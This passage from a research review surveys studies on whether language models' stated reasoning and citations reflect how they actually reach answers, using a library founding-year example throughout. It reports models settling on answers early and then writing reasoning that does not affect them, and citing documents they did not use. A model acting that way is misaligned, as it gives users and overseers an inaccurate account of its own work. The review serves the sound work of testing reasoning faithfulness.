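The explanations were still useful for catching mistakes. When Ye and Durrett rejected answers whose explanations didn't match the statements and used the model's next candidate instead, accuracy rose from 52% to 75%. An operator could likewise check whether the years in a model's reasoning appear in the documents it names. This check would reveal misquotations, but not whether the quoted year decided the answer.

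### Erasing what the model knows

If researchers remove the sentence "copper conducts electricity" from a model's reasoning, the model can still use that fact to answer. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to remove the knowledge itself from the model in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*.

In one study, researchers trained a separate copy of a model for each sentence of its reasoning, making that sentence less likely, then asked the copy for an answer without any reasoning. They counted the reasoning as faithful if at least one of these copies changed its answer. The copies still gave the same answers to about 95% or more of the other questions tested, so the training had not simply damaged the model.

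Across four small models and four sets of questions, erasing a sentence changed between 22% and 71% of the answers. Inserting a mistake into the text, as Lanham and colleagues did, changed between 16% and 65%. Erasing changed more answers in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

Tutek and colleagues treat their figures as a minimum. An answer may stay the same after erasure because the reasoning was unfaithful, because the erasure failed, or because the model had another way to reach the answer. Removing documents raises the same problem. If three documents give 1934 and the reasoning cites only one, removing that document may not change the answer, even if the model used it.

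Their method could also err in the other direction. Some reasoning steps state the answer outright, and training a model to make such a step less likely could push it away from that answer even if it had not used the step. The effect of erasing a step also had a correlation of only 0.15 with how well people thought the step supported the answer.

### Models that correct their own reasoning

Inserted errors are harder to interpret in reasoning models, because the models often notice them. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models on 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic that all nine had solved. They altered the reasoning at five points, for example by inserting a false fact, a wrong step or an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia, and had the model continue from there eight times.

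The models nearly always recovered, reaching the right answer in most of the eight attempts. After a false rule about multiplying by 9, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and then solved the problem.

These models clearly took the inserted error into account and rejected it. The Wikipedia paragraph made their reasoning 53% to 665% longer, depending on the model. By the logic of the 2023 tests, however, an unchanged answer after an inserted error is a sign that the model ignored its reasoning.

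Paraphrasing, which had made little difference in 2023, lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. About 8% of the sentences that followed a paraphrase expressed doubt, compared with about 15% normally, and most models' reasoning became much shorter. A changed answer after paraphrasing may therefore mean that the model checked its work less, rather than that the original wording contained hidden information.

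Experiments that cut the reasoning short suggest that reasoning models often settle on an answer early. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), researchers made models answer MMLU questions before they had finished reasoning, and these early answers often matched the final ones. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that models from three families typically committed to an answer after a single pivotal step. The models often went on to express doubts and check their work, but the probability of the final answer hardly changed.

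*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that, for nearly all the models it tested, the final answer became more likely as more of the reasoning was supplied. It takes this as evidence that the models use their reasoning. The two findings are compatible, because sudden jumps at different points on different questions would look like a gradual rise once averaged.

A model could therefore settle on 1934 early and then write a careful comparison of the two documents that doesn't affect its answer.

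### When the tests disagree

How often changing the reasoning changes the answer can depend on the type of edit. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set. Wrong reasoning changed answers more often. It changed more than half of every model's answers on questions about anachronisms, even though reasoning had helped accuracy least on those questions. So a model may follow its stated reasoning to a different answer even when it doesn't need that reasoning to answer the question.

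How a model ranks against others can also depend on the test. On StrategyQA, one of the question sets that Tutek and colleagues used, the small model Phi-3 looked the least faithful of the four models when they erased knowledge (22%) and the most faithful when they inserted mistakes (50%). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that such tests capture different aspects of faithfulness and are not interchangeable.

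Intervention tests and planted-cue tests can give conflicting results for a similar reason. Zaman and Srivastava took cases in which the reasoning did not mention a cue and replaced that reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, they counted the original reasoning as faithful. Reasoning that never mentions the cue can pass this test, as long as the model needs that reasoning to reach the answer the cue suggests.

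Another problem is that edited reasoning may be unlike anything the model would write. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that such edits had small and unstable effects on models' decisions. They recommend having the model continue from the same point many times and selecting the continuations with the desired property. For the library question, researchers could compare continuations in which the model itself wrote that Document B was more reliable with those in which it didn't. This method also helps with deletions, because a model may write a deleted sentence again.

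Edited reasoning can change an answer through its tone as well as its content. The benchmark *RFEval* (2026) has a language model write flawed reasoning about several passages, for example by overlooking a key fact or mixing up two passages, and instructs it to sound confident and not hedge. Removing doubt can lower accuracy by itself, so a changed answer might be due to the tone instead of the flaw.

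Models may also behave differently if they detect edits to their reasoning, but this is probably a smaller problem. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models were only slightly able to detect such edits.

### Whether a cited document influenced the answer

Citations, like stated reasoning, may not reflect how a model reached its answer. If a model answers "1934 [Document B]", a user will assume that it got the year from Document B. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced the statement. If the model recalled the year from its training and then looked for a document to match, the citation would be correct but unfaithful.

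Under one proposal, a faithful citation should meet two conditions. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or reach the same statement in another way. If someone adds an irrelevant document, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does.

They tested the second condition on Command R+, a 2024 model trained to answer with citations. They took short phrases the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to the end of other documents. When the model repeated the phrase in its new answer, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if that document was a random one, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

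Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful. That is too strong a claim about ordinary answers, because the researchers had planted the phrases. A relevant document that ends with the right answer may also look like genuine support. The experiment does show that matching words can be enough to make a model cite a document.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the first condition. They took questions where the same number, usually a year, appeared in the model's answer and in the retrieved passages. They replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages and asked the questions again. If the model gave the false number, it had followed the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had relied on memory.

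Six models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters repeated the original number in 1.2% to 15.7% of the clear cases. The four largest included citations in 89% to 100% of these answers, about as often as when they followed the passages. These citations were wrong because the passages no longer contained the original number.

These rates don't show how often models rely on memory when passages are unaltered. A model may normally use the passage and rely on memory only when the passage looks wrong. The results fit this explanation, because models kept the original more often when the change was larger. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 4.6% of cases when the false year was 2 to 5 years off, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off.

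Programs that check whether a passage supports a claim were no better than chance at identifying which answers the model gave from memory. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That could well happen with unaltered passages, but in this experiment no passage agreed with the original number, so the programs also missed a plain mismatch.

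In 26% of its records, Qwen2.5-14B acknowledged the conflict without an instruction to do so. It gave the number from the passages, added the one it had learned in training and wrote that the source seemed wrong. The other five models did this less than 1% of the time.

### Removing or reversing one source

The same approach can test whether a model's report of a conflict depends on the conflict. In the library example, the model reports that the documents disagree and prefers 1934 because Document B quotes the building register. Researchers could give it the following versions and record its report and answer.

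| Version | Document A | Document B, with the register | Expected report | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1931 | 1934 | A gives 1931, B gives 1934 | 1934 |
| One source changed | 1931 | 1931 | No conflict | 1931 |
| One source removed | 1931 | – | No conflict | 1931 |
| Years reversed | 1934 | 1931 | A gives 1934, B gives 1931 | 1931 |

If the model still reports a conflict when both documents give 1931, the report is a false alarm and doesn't depend on the disagreement.

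If the model still answers 1934 after the report is removed, it probably got the year from memory. If it still answers 1934 after the years are swapped, its answer depends on the year rather than the register. An answer of 1931 would fit the stated reason, but also a tendency to choose the second document, so the researchers should repeat the test with the document order reversed.

They could also change the reason itself, for example by having Document B quote a local blog instead of the register. If the model still favors Document B as strongly as before, the register was probably not the real reason. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more self-consistent, describes a general version of this test, in which researchers change the factor given as decisive in the reasoning and check whether the model then behaves as that reasoning implies.

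Changing a source is usually more informative than removing it. Abbas and colleagues found that measures based on deleting passages were only modestly better than chance at identifying answers that came from the model's memory. After a deletion, the model can still get the same answer from another passage or from memory, whereas inserting a false value forces it to choose between that value and the original answer. Deletion also reduces the number of documents, which could affect whether the model reports a conflict.

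The change has to cover every place where the original information appears. In their first version, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a model could still read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this roughly halved the rates. If several documents give 1934, researchers would need to change all of them to remove the conflict.

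No published study seems to have run the full test on conflicting documents, although several have run parts of it. Hou and colleagues edited the contradiction out of some passages, but they asked about the conflict separately from the original question, so they couldn't check whether the report and the answer changed together. Park and colleagues made a similar comparison, but the response for reporting a conflict was the single word "conflict", which didn't include an answer. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* also compared samples with and without a conflict, but did so to study the models' activations.

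Luo and colleagues came close to testing this for conflicts between a document and the model's memory. They used questions that every model had answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document, then added a contradicting document and recorded the chosen answer and any mention of the contradiction. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) has eight models answer a question, then shows them a document that contradicts the right answer and examines the reasoning behind their final choice.

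*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) edits documents to create two versions of the evidence for each question, has the model write reasoning for each, and then pairs each version with the reasoning written for the other. If the documents give 1931 and the supplied reasoning concludes 1934, the model's answer shows which it follows. However, each version of the evidence supports only one answer, so the documents within it don't conflict with each other.

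The full test would not require access to a model's activations, so researchers could also run it on commercial models. *WikiContradict* would be a good place to start because they would only need to edit one passage in each pair.
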